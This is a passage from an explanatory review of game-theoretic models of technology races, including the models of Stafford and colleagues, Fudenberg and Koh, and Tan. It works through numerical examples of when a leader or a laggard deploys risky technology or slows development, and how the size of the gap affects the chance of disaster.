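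The upper limit on the gap at which the laggard gambles also disappears if an accident can happen only when the laggard wins, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and a technology built by gambling has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins the race. The laggard's expected loss from a disaster is then one fifth of its chance of winning. That loss is 10 points when the players are level but less than half a point at a gap of 4. The laggard gambles at every gap above about 0.44.

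The overall disaster risk still rises and then falls as the gap grows. It is zero at smaller gaps, where the laggard plays safe, and jumps to about 4% when the laggard begins to gamble. It then falls to 1.6% at a gap of 2 and 0.2% at a gap of 4, because a laggard that far behind hardly ever wins. Predicting the risk therefore requires knowing whether a losing developer can cause a disaster, as well as whether it gambles.

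### Waiting for the last round

With more rounds to come, a laggard can postpone the gamble. *A Stochastic Differential Game with Safe and Risky Choices* (McNamara, 1988) studies a contest with a fixed end in which the players control only the variance and each tries to maximise its chance of being ahead at the end. Gambling in that contest carries no risk of disaster. When gambling does risk disaster, the laggard has a reason to delay, since it may turn out not to need the gamble.

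Suppose two rounds remain in the illustration, the leader never gambles, and the risk of disaster subtracts 10 points from the benefit of each gamble. The laggard then plays safe in the first round at every gap. At a gap of 1.75, for example, gambling immediately and then playing safe would raise its chance of winning by 10.9 points, which leaves a benefit of 0.9 points after the risk of disaster. But gambling now also makes the gap less likely to be in the range where gambling is worthwhile in the last round, which subtracts another 1.2 points. The laggard is therefore slightly better off waiting.

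The laggard's chance of gambling in the last round depends on the gap at the start. It is 39% if the laggard starts 0.3 behind, 67% at 1.5, 30% at 3 and less than 1% at 5. Middle-sized gaps are still the most dangerous, but the limits are less sharp because a laggard that starts too close or too far behind to gamble in a single round may drift into the range where it does.

Waiting makes sense only if the laggard can count on another round. If there is a 10% chance that the race will end after the first round, a laggard 1.75 behind gambles at once. In races like Liu's, where the leader could make the final discovery at any moment, a laggard therefore has less reason to wait.

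### If the leader can respond

A leader that sees the laggard gambling may want to copy it. According to Rtischev, the economists Aron and Lazear compare this to a sailing race. Nearby boats share the same wind, so the leading boat does best to copy the course of the boat behind, even if it believes another course is faster. Cabral suspects that a leader would pull further ahead if it could see the laggard's choice before making its own, and that a laggard would gain some protection if it could see the leader's choice.

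Copying the laggard's gamble helps the leader only if their results are sufficiently correlated. In the illustration, a laggard 2 behind that gambles has a 16% chance of winning if the leader makes predictable progress. Suppose the leader also gambles, with the same standard deviation of 2. If the results are perfectly correlated, the gap never changes and the laggard cannot win. The laggard's chance is about 1% at a correlation of 0.9 and 24% if the results are independent. The correlation must be above 0.5 for the leader to benefit from copying.

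A leader that can choose the size of its gamble may benefit from gambling even when its luck is independent of the laggard's. *Risk-Bearing in a Winner-Take-All Contest* (Rtischev, 2008) studies two players with unequal wealth who can bet in a lottery before a prize goes to whichever of them is then richer. Suppose they start with 5 and 3, and the lottery has a 30% chance of paying a profit of twice the stake, so bets lose 10% on average. The poorer player bets just over 1, enough to edge ahead if it wins. If the richer player doesn't bet, it loses the prize 30% of the time. If it responds with a tiny bet, it stays ahead when both win, and loses the prize only 21% of the time.

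Each player would rather bet second, and a richer player who has to bet first may bet more than the poorer one. When players can take turns raising their bets, the poorer player starts and the richer player responds with the small defensive bet.

If using the risky route were equally dangerous however small the bet, this defence would add to the risk. If each player that gambled had an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the defence would raise the overall chance of disaster from 10% to 19%. It would also improve the leader's chance of winning by 9 percentage points, so a leader that considered the extra risk as bad as a 10-point drop in its chance of winning would let the laggard gamble alone.

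## A race with random progress in which a capable laggard raises the risk

A laggard can gamble on untried research, as in the examples above, or by deploying a technology it has built but does not yet understand. Stafford and colleagues model the second gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, as part of a race between two states. In their model, whether a gap is safer than a tie depends on how much the states mind losing and how much the laggard could achieve with the technology it already has.

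The paper opens with a case from 1942. The physicist Edward Teller, meeting colleagues at Berkeley to discuss an atomic bomb, calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The calculation turned out to be flawed, but some worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building a bomb too.

The paper is still a working paper, and its latest draft appears to be from November 2022. Fudenberg and Koh cite that draft in September 2026.

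### Three levels of knowledge

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both states can see. At the end of every period, each state below level 3 has a chance α of moving up one level, whatever happens to its rival. A laggard can therefore catch up or overtake by luck.

In every period, each state also decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, which version. Its knowledge limits how capable a version it can deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy either a powerful version at the limit of its knowledge or a safer version one level below. A state at level 1 can deploy only one version, which is at the limit of its knowledge.

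An attempt to deploy can end in three ways:

- It causes a disaster. The probability is δ₀ for a version at the limit of the state's knowledge and δ₁, which is smaller, for a version one level below.
- It fails harmlessly, and the race goes on. The probability is σ₂ for a level-2 version and σ₁, which is larger, for a level-1 version.
- It succeeds, and the state wins the race.

If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally capable. The other state gets its turn only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can deploy with no risk of disaster and wins if it gets the first attempt.

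A disaster gives both states −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity. These are the one-shot model's payoffs minus 1, so the states' preferences are the same. Unlike in that model, a laggard can cause a disaster while still behind, and a state can wait for better knowledge.

The leader can also choose a safer version that is as capable as the laggard's only version but less likely to cause a disaster, because the leader understands it better. If the laggard catches up, it gains the same option.

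### When a gap is riskier than a tie

Stafford and colleagues compare the overall disaster risk when one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1 (the gap) with the risk when both are at level 2 (the tie). According to their second proposition, the comparison depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, their term for the probability that an attempt with a level-1 version ends the race, by success or by disaster. This probability is 1 − σ₁, written *p* below.

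| Enmity × low-tech performance | Result |
|---|---|
| At most 2δ₁ | No risk in either position |
| Above 2δ₁, up to a threshold τ | The tie is riskier |
| Above τ | The gap is riskier |

They prove this for a low δ₁, an intermediate δ₀, and progress that is either slow enough or fast enough. The threshold τ lies between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁.

The boundary is at 2δ₁ because the states are tied. If both wait until one masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing and an expected payoff of −*e*/2. A state that deploys the safer version instead has a probability *p* of ending the race, which spares it that expected loss, and a probability δ₁ of causing a disaster. Deploying is worthwhile if *pe*/2 > δ₁, or equivalently *ep* > 2δ₁. Below that point, both states can wait for a technology with no risk.

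The boundary at τ comes from the laggard's behavior in the gap. Above τ, the laggard deploys its only version, which is at the limit of its knowledge. If it caught up, it would switch to an equally capable but less dangerous version, so the risk would fall.

This happens only when enmity and low-tech performance are both high. When enmity is low, the laggard gains little by preventing its rival's win, even if its own technology works well. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a new American weapon. Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to match it, but Russia might. If its technology performs poorly, a laggard that dreads losing still has no reason to deploy, because its attempts would cause disasters and hardly ever win.

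### An example with slow progress

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the values with which Stafford and colleagues illustrate the three regions, δ₀ = 0.11, δ₁ = 0.01 and σ₂ = 0.75. It sets low-tech performance at 0.14. Each attempt then has these chances:

| Attempt | Success | Disaster | Harmless failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, powerful version | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| Leader, safer version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
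| Laggard, only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |

Suppose progress is so slow that once a state starts deploying, the race almost always ends before either state learns anything more. Suppose also that the leader is deploying its safer version, which is its best choice unless enmity is low.

If one of the leader's attempts ends the race, there is a 1/14 chance that it ended in disaster and a 13/14 chance that the leader won. The laggard's expected loss is (1 + 13*e*)/14. If one of the laggard's own attempts ends the race, there is an 11/14 chance of disaster and a 3/14 chance that the laggard won, so its expected loss is 11/14. The laggard therefore deploys when 11 is less than 1 + 13*e*, which means an enmity above 10/13, or about 0.77. In general, it deploys when

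*e*(*p* − δ₁) > δ₀ − δ₁.

The right-hand side is the extra risk of disaster in the laggard's attempt compared with the leader's. The left-hand side is the rival's chance of success, weighted by how much the laggard would mind it. In this example τ is about 0.108, the product of 10/13 and 0.14.

Once the laggard deploys, both states are using equally capable versions and are equally likely to end the race, so the overall disaster risk is the average of 1/14 and 11/14, which is 3/7, or 43%. In a tie, both states deploy the safer version and the risk is 1/14, or 7%.

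| Enmity | Leader in the gap | Laggard in the gap | Risk in the gap | Risk in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.14 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 0.15 | Waits | Waits | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.15 to 0.77 | Deploys safer version | Waits | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Above 0.77 | Deploys safer version | Deploys | 43% | 7.1% |

In the third row, the risk is almost the same whether one state or two are deploying the safer version, because one of that version's attempts will end the race in either case. The tie is slightly riskier when progress is a little faster, because the race ends sooner with two states deploying, which leaves less time for anyone to master the technology. With a 1% chance of progress each period, the value Stafford and colleagues use, the risk is 6.73% in the gap and 6.76% in the tie.

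So for most levels of enmity in this example, a leader's advantage over its rival adds almost no safety. When the gap is riskier than the tie, the difference is large. With the same 1% chance of progress, the laggard starts deploying at an enmity of about 0.79, and the risk is then 41% in the gap and 7% in the tie.

The example also shows why neither high enmity nor good technology alone is enough to make the laggard deploy. For these values, the model's assumptions keep low-tech performance between 0.11 and 0.15. At 0.12, the laggard deploys only if enmity is above 0.91. Even at 0.15, enmity must be above 0.71.

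### A laggard too far behind to try

In the main model, only a one-level gap matters, because a state at level 3 wins immediately. But Stafford and colleagues also discuss laggards that are further behind, meaning that their technology would rarely work. They observe that risk is often lowest when the laggard is unlikely to succeed even if it cuts corners. A "frustrated but incapable" laggard becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up.

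The same example shows the whole pattern if enmity is set to 0.9 and only the laggard's chance of success varies. The leader's chances stay as before, and the laggard's chance of disaster stays at 11% per attempt.

| Laggard's position | Success per attempt | Does it deploy? | Overall disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 1% | No | 7% |
| Just capable enough to try | 1.2% | Yes | 46% |
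| Closer | 3% | Yes | 43% |
| Level with the leader | 13% | Yes, the safer version | 7% |

Risk rises as the gap opens and falls again once the gap is wide enough. It changes abruptly because deploying is a yes-or-no decision. A laggard is most dangerous when it has only just become willing to deploy, because when it ends the race by deploying, the result is almost always a disaster.

Unlike the laggard with one round left in the previous section, this one can try every period. Even a small chance of success per attempt can therefore add up to a substantial chance of winning, so the laggard stops trying only when it is nearly incapable.

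Stafford and colleagues conclude that if a laggard is about to deploy something dangerous, third countries could make the race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Because these policies are opposites, a country that misjudges the laggard's capability could choose the one that raises risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that reducing enmity or discouraging both sides from deploying may be better. In their model, reducing enmity never increases the lowest achievable risk.

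### Why the leader hurries too

A leader can prevent the laggard's accident by winning first. Stafford and colleagues compare this to preventive attacks in international relations, where a state strikes early because it expects its position to get worse.

Suppose the laggard in the example deploys every period. If the leader waits, the laggard's attempts end the race and the overall risk is 11/14, or 79%. If the leader deploys its safer version, the risk falls to 43%. If it deploys its powerful version, the risk is 54%, because that version is as dangerous as the laggard's.

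The leader would choose the safer version here even if it did not mind losing. By contrast, a leader with no enmity would wait if it expected the laggard to wait while behind, because waiting gives it a chance to master the technology first. It would deploy only to prevent the laggard from causing a disaster.

At high enmity, the leader in this example deploys the safer version whatever the laggard does. The laggard can change the leader's choice when the powerful version succeeds more often. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and the powerful version still causes a disaster in 11% of attempts but now succeeds in 29%. If the laggard waits, the leader prefers the safer version, which carries an overall risk of 7% instead of the powerful version's 27.5%. If the laggard deploys, the leader switches to the powerful version, because ending the race quickly reduces the overall risk from 43% to 36%.

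The leader takes more risk in each attempt, but this makes the race safer than caution would. Someone who looked only at the leader's deployment would see a state with a clear advantage choosing the more dangerous technology, and might blame the leader for danger that the laggard created.

Tan (2025) reaches a harsher conclusion about preemption in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a race to build artificial general intelligence. A player that waits is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival, so the loss from the disaster appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out when they decide whether to deploy first. Making the disaster worse therefore doesn't deter them, and it widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which they deploy even though the expected result is negative.

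Such a cancellation can occur if the laggard's attempts are no more dangerous than the leader's. In the laggard's condition from the example, δ₀ − δ₁ would then be zero, and the laggard would deploy at any positive enmity, however terrible the disaster. But in the model of Stafford and colleagues, the laggard's attempts are much more dangerous, so the size of the disaster matters. If the disaster became twice as bad while losing stayed the same, an enmity of 0.9 would become 0.45, and the laggard would stop deploying. Fear of a disaster can therefore restrain a laggard only if the laggard believes that its own deployment would add to the danger.

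### How safer technology can make the race riskier

The first proposition of Stafford and colleagues concerns the safety of the technology, not the size of the gap. Making the most powerful version safer reduces the risk each time a state deploys it, but can also lead states to deploy that version when they would otherwise have used a safer one. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer.

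Stafford and colleagues prove that, in a tie, this can raise the overall risk. As δ₀ increases from a low level, the lowest achievable risk rises at first, because both states deploy the powerful version, which is becoming more dangerous. Once δ₀ is high enough, the states can sustain an equilibrium in which both use the safer version, so the risk drops and then stays constant as δ₀ increases further. The result requires low-tech performance in an intermediate range and a sufficiently low δ₁. Their numerical calculations show the same pattern in the gap.

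In the paper's illustration, the safer version fails harmlessly half the time and causes a disaster 5% of the time. The powerful version fails harmlessly only 5% of the time, and each state has a 25% chance of progress per period. These values give the following risks for a tie. This calculation is again not from the paper.

| Chance that the powerful version causes a disaster | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
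|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The states use the safer version wherever the risk is 8.7% and the powerful version everywhere else. At an enmity of 0.3, they switch to the powerful version when its chance of disaster falls below about 21%. Reducing that chance from 30% to 20% would therefore more than double the overall risk, and researchers would have to lower it to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at 30%.

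The switch occurs at about 34% when enmity is 0.6. Suppose the powerful version initially causes a disaster 30% of the time. When enmity is high, the states are already deploying it, so any improvement makes the race safer, but when enmity is low, a modest improvement makes the race more dangerous. Safety research is therefore more likely to increase the risk between rivals that would otherwise have been careful.

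The leader's behaviour also depends on what it expects to happen if the laggard catches up. At an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that states deploy at the limit of their knowledge in every position if δ₀ is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can wait. Above 20%, the leader can wait as well, although its own safer version is no more dangerous than before. It now expects both states to use the safer version if they draw level, so it has less to fear from losing its lead.

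Autonomous weapons may be a practical case. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of accidents. If engineers made these weapons somewhat safer, governments might judge them safe enough to deploy even though substantial risks remained.

How often safety research would backfire in this way is uncertain. Stafford and colleagues write in their abstract that risk compensation will leave safety improvements "attenuated or reversed" when competitors are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. Several of the same researchers built a companion model, available as an interactive tool in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022). Announcing the tool, Modeling Cooperation call a full reversal highly unlikely in practice. In the companion model, a full reversal requires both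 an improvement that applies at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding the winner.

They regard a partial loss of the benefit as more common, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets. Competition makes the loss larger because a company can use a safety improvement to take more risk and outperform its rivals. But a company already at the limit of attainable performance can't convert extra safety into more performance, so the full benefit remains. This agrees with the right-hand column above, where a safety improvement helps once the states are using the most powerful version.

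In a different race model, by Fudenberg and Koh, a lower risk above the safety threshold favours racing over pacing, which means slowing development to stay within the threshold. An advance that makes reckless development less dangerous can therefore encourage it. Raising the threshold more quickly favours pacing, because firms give up less by holding back when the amount they can do safely grows faster.

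Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes do more good by working on a less powerful version. In the tie example with an enmity of 0.3, suppose the powerful version causes a disaster 20% of the time, so both states use it and the overall risk is 21%. Cutting the safer version's chance of disaster from 5% to 3% changes which version the states want to deploy, so both can switch to the safer one and the overall risk falls to about 5%.

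### What survives when the rules change

The main model assumes that a state can eventually master the technology completely, which gives both sides a strong reason to wait. In one extension, Stafford and colleagues make level 3 no safer than the other levels for a state deploying at the limit of its knowledge, though an attempt at that level is more likely to succeed. Overall risk still rises and then falls as δ₀ increases.

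Removing the safe level also allows a gap of two levels, between a state at level 3 and one at level 1, so this extension compares gap sizes more directly than the main model does. The large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, but it is the safest position when either is low.

Another extension considers accidents that mainly harm the state that deployed the technology, as many do. Stafford and colleagues mention the American military's rapid modernisation of its aircraft during the Second World War, when aviation accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people. With private risks, a leader no longer needs to deploy early to protect itself from a laggard's accident, but both propositions still hold. The main result does not depend on that reason for preemption, because a laggard can still decide that the chance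 of winning is worth the danger to itself.

The propositions also hold for three or more players. With three players, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity or low-tech performance is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, having two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either of those arrangements.

In the main model, if even the safer version is dangerous enough, states in a tie don't deploy until someone reaches level 3. The tie then carries no risk, while the gap may carry some. If both versions carry little risk, states may deploy at the limit of their knowledge in every position. The tie is still safer when enmity and low-tech performance are high enough, even though states are no more careful, because the laggard's catching up makes it more likely that a state will win or master the technology before a disaster occurs.

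### Fixed progress and the most cautious equilibrium

Knowledge in the model grows at a fixed average pace and research costs nothing, so a leader can't speed up to escape a rival and a laggard can't save money by dropping out. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if competing were expensive, a state might deploy a dangerous technology simply to end the race and stop paying for it. They expect this to be rare, because states usually have other ways to gain an advantage before the cost of a particular race becomes unbearable.

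If a laggard had to pay to stay in the race, as in Liu's model, it might quit at a gap where it would otherwise deploy, which would make large gaps safer. But a laggard about to run out of money would have less reason to wait for better knowledge. The model does not determine which effect would be stronger.

A state's chance of ending the race also depends on the version it deploys, not on how far it is ahead, so a state can win while level or behind. Stafford and colleagues contrast this with races that end when one player gets so far ahead that the other gives up, which they think would resemble Hörner's perpetual race. They expect effort and corner-cutting in such a race to be greatest near the point where the laggard gives up, because a small change in position matters most there. The most dangerous gap could then be close to the largest one at which the laggard still competes.

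The model can have several equilibria. Stafford and colleagues study the one with the lowest overall disaster risk among those in which both states follow the same strategy and do not randomise, and they describe the results as a best case. In their calculations, the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to take risks is moderate, because each state is then willing to hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

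In the slow-progress example, if enmity is above about 0.95, it is also an equilibrium for both states to deploy the powerful version in a tie, because a state that expects its rival to use the powerful version does better to use it too. The overall risk in the tie is then 44%, compared with 7% when both use the safer version.

At the same enmity, the risk with a gap is 43%, because the leader still prefers the safer version and the laggard still deploys. A laggard that catches up therefore makes the race much safer if both states expect restraint, and very slightly more dangerous if both expect recklessness. The states' positions and payoffs are identical in the two cases, so the size of the gap and the level of enmity are not enough to predict the risk.

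## Why a leader may take more risk as its lead grows

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a leader may hurry because the laggard could win or cause an accident. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the laggard cannot cause a disaster while it stays behind, and it cannot overtake a leader that moves at full speed. Even so, a leader with a long lead may race into danger when it would have slowed down with a short one.

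This reverses the baseline result. Here, a leader that slows down gives up its lead in return for the rival slowing down too, but the rival does so only after catching up. The further behind the rival is, the longer the leader has to wait for it to slow down.

The idea of pacing comes from a public call in September 2026 by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-maximising firms would slow development without government intervention.

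### A race against a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. A safety threshold also moves forward, at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot influence. The threshold could represent the state of AI safety research or how well institutions have prepared. A firm at full speed moves faster than the threshold, and a firm at speed *g* keeps pace with it.

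The risk depends only on the capability frontier, meaning the capability of the leading firm. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above it. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until the threshold rises to its level.

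There is no finish line and no single prize. A firm earns profits throughout, at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is larger than β and both are positive. Development itself costs nothing. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, and a disaster ends the profits of both. They ignore the harm to everyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which counted some of it would find restraint easier to sustain.

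Because profit grows exponentially with the lead, losing a given amount of lead reduces the leader's profit by the same fraction whether the lead is long or short. The effect of the gap therefore does not come from each step of a long lead being worth a larger fraction of profit.

### Racing, pacing and three levels of risk

Fudenberg and Koh build their analysis around two simple strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firm's position:

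- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead chooses its best response to a rival that is racing to catch up. It may slow down at once, race a little further and then pause, or race forever.
- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and move along with it once they reach it. If they are above it, they pause until it catches up, unless they are so far above it that they prefer to race on.

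The follower has good reasons to race because it earns more as it advances, and its progress adds no risk while it stays behind the frontier. If it moved slowly, it would also make slowing down less attractive to the leader.

Whether these strategies are equilibria depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. The actual hazard may rise as a race goes on, so they replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth exactly as much. Their first theorem divides races into three regions:

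| Effective hazard | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium. Firms level on the threshold never pace for good |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

Each cutoff compares the danger of racing with the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing. If both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth because its own capability grows more slowly, but gains (1 − *g*)β because its rival's does too, for a net loss of (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this net loss, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, and either can secure at least the value of joint racing by racing alone.

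A firm that slows alone loses the full (1 − *g*)α because nothing offsets the loss. When the hazard is above this higher cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains from a period of safe development even if its rival never slows down.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but each races if it expects the other to race forever. This region has width (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because one firm's progress hurts the other.

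### The lead at which slowing stops paying

Fudenberg and Koh show that in the pacing equilibrium, if the follower is further behind but the frontier stays the same distance above the threshold, a leader that would have slowed may race instead, but never the reverse. This result is in the proof of the first theorem, not in its statement.

Their numerical example is enough to work this out. It sets α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, with a hazard that is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it. The effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Suppose the leader is at the threshold and ahead by a gap *G*. All values below are multiples of the leader's current profit rate.

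If the leader races forever, the follower races too and the gap never changes. Profit grows at a rate of α − β = 1, the leader discounts at a rate of 3, and the danger effectively adds 0.9 to the discount rate. Racing forever is therefore worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345, whatever the size of the gap.

If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, three things determine the value:

1. The follower closes the gap at a speed of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so it catches up after 2*G* units of time.
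2. Until then, the leader's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 1 and the follower's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. The leader's profit stays flat. A flat profit forever would be worth 1/3, or 0.333.
3. Once the firms are level, both pace and their profits grow at 0.5. From that point the future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.4.

Discounting over the wait multiplies the later value by exp(−3 × 2*G*), so slowing is worth

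0.333 + 0.067 × exp(−6*G*).

Waiting by itself yields 0.333, less than the 0.345 from racing. It is worthwhile only because of the prospect of shared restraint at the end, and that prospect loses value quickly as the wait gets longer.

| Lead | Time until the follower catches up | Value of slowing | Value of racing | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.345 | Slows |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Slows |
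| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Slows |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Races |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.339 | 0.345 | Races |

The two values are equal when exp(−6*G*) = 1/5.8, which gives a lead of ln(5.8)/6, or about 0.293. The model's time unit has no fixed length in years, but the discount rate gives a rough conversion. If firms discount the future at 30% a year, one unit is ten years. A firm at full speed would then need about three years to cover the distance of the cutoff lead, and the follower would need almost six years to close the gap.

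A slightly larger lead can make the race much more dangerous. With a lead of 0.29, the leader slows down, the follower catches up, and both then stay on the threshold with no risk. With a lead of 0.30, the leader races forever. The chance of a disaster is then about 33% within half a unit of time and 80% within one unit, and it approaches certainty as the race goes on. In the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, the larger lead would be safer.

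The lead never widens in this equilibrium because the follower races whenever it is behind, so the result compares races that start with different leads. Within a single race, the starting lead determines whether the leader races or slows. If the leader slows, its lead shrinks, which makes it even more willing to keep slowing. If it races, its lead stays the same, so it still has the same reason to race.

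### Racing first and pausing later

The table leaves out a third option: the leader could race past the threshold for a while, gain the extra growth, and then pause to let the follower and the threshold catch up. If this were better than both other options at a lead of 0.293, the cutoff would have to move.

In this example, the option to delay the slowdown does not change the lead at which slowing at once and racing forever are equally good. At that lead, each is worth 0.345. Racing until the frontier is 0.1 above the threshold and then pausing is worth about 0.343, and pausing later than that is worth even less. At shorter leads, delaying the slowdown is even worse relative to slowing at once. At longer leads, every plan that ends in a slowdown loses value, while racing forever does not.

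The last two steps are central to Fudenberg and Koh's proof. A wider gap lowers the value of slowing down at any time, and it lowers the value of slowing now more than the value of slowing later. Both changes give the leader more reason to race.

The answer could change if the danger rose more gently. With the same kind of hazard but an effective level of 0.7, a leader would never slow exactly at the threshold, however short its lead. The first steps into the dangerous region carry almost no risk, so the leader would either race slightly past the threshold before pausing or race forever. Fudenberg and Koh also give a case in which a leader that starts above the threshold does best to race a little further before pausing.

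A leader that is already above the threshold is somewhat harder to slow. In the main example, a leader 0.1 above the threshold slows only if its lead is below about 0.27. If the frontier is more than about 0.65 above the threshold, even firms with no gap between them keep racing, because if they paused, they would lose growth and still be in danger for a long time. Narrowing the gap therefore does little good when the frontier is that far above the threshold.

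### When the size of the lead stops mattering

At a higher hazard, a leader on the threshold slows at every gap. If the effective hazard is 1.1, for example, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 1.1), or 0.323. Slowing is worth more than 0.333, even if the follower is so far behind that it will hardly ever catch up. Avoiding the danger is now enough reason to slow, so the leader no longer needs the follower's restraint as a reward.

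The next table shows how the cutoff changes between these extremes. It assumes that the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold and otherwise uses the example's numbers. Fudenberg and Koh show that with such a hazard, the leader's best choice is always either to slow at once or to race forever.

| Hazard above the threshold | Leads at which a leader on the threshold slows |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None |
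| 0.6 | Up to 0.04 |
| 0.7 | Up to 0.10 |
| 0.8 | Up to 0.17 |
| 0.9 | Up to 0.29 |
| 0.95 | Up to 0.41 |
| 0.99 | Up to 0.68 |
| 1 or more | All |

A modest improvement in safety can therefore make a leader stop holding back, as it could in the model of Stafford and colleagues, but here that depends on the size of the lead. If the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.8, a leader that is 0.1 ahead still slows down and the race stays safe, but a leader that is 0.2 ahead switches to racing. The risk of disaster then rises from zero to eventual certainty.

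The speed of the safety threshold matters at least as much. At a hazard of 0.9, a leader slows for leads up to 0.15 if the threshold moves at 0.4, for leads up to 0.29 if it moves at 0.5, and for every lead if it moves at 0.6. A faster threshold also makes the follower close the gap more slowly, which gives the leader less reason to slow, but in these cases the gain from faster safe growth is much larger.

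Patience also favors pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower discount rate never shrinks the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium. At least with these numbers, a lower rate also raises the longest lead at which a leader will slow, since a patient leader minds the wait less. At a hazard of 0.9, this cutoff is 0.17 for a discount rate of 5, 0.29 for 3 and 0.46 for 2.

### Agreements that depend on the past

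When Fudenberg and Koh let strategies depend on the past as well as the current state, a firm can punish its rival for breaking a promise to pace. Both firms could then pace until one of them races, and race forever after that.

For firms that start level on the threshold, the threat of a future race cannot create an interest in restraint that they do not already have. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. With the exponential profits described above, this is the same condition as before. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only possible outcome, even if they can base their choices on past actions.

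Memory can also support unsafe cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which firms that start level take turns racing. One races while the other waits, then they swap, and if either breaks the pattern, both race forever. If the firms are patient enough, both earn more than they would by pacing, because each profits greatly from its turns in front. But the firm whose turn it is to race pushes the frontier above the threshold, which exposes both to disaster.

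### A disaster too large to matter

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger favours pacing. In the model of Tan, as noted above, a worse disaster deters nobody.

Tan's argument compares two payoffs at the moment of deployment. Let *V* be the value of the technology, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player and *I* the cost of deploying. In a winner-takes-all race:

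- The player that deploys first gets π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*.
- The player that comes second gets −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is in both lines and cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever *V* is above *I*/π.

Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster costs 100 and deployment costs 10. Each player prefers to lead once *V* passes 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 37.5. If *V* is 30, the first player expects to lose 6 by deploying, but does so anyway because it would expect to lose 20 by coming second. If a disaster costs 1,000 instead, the first threshold is still 12.5 and the second rises to 262.5, so the suicide region between them becomes ten times as wide.

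The algebra is right, but it compares leading only with following. It omits a third possibility, in which neither player deploys for now and neither suffers a disaster. If holding back led to that outcome, a player would compare deploying with a payoff of zero and wait until *V* reached 37.5. The size of the disaster would then strongly affect when the player deployed.

Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence illustrates this. The damage from war deters nuclear powers because a state that refrains from a first strike can expect its rival to refrain too. Peace then continues, so the payoff from waiting is about zero. The threshold for striking first is then (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises with the damage from war. With the numbers above, it is again 37.5.

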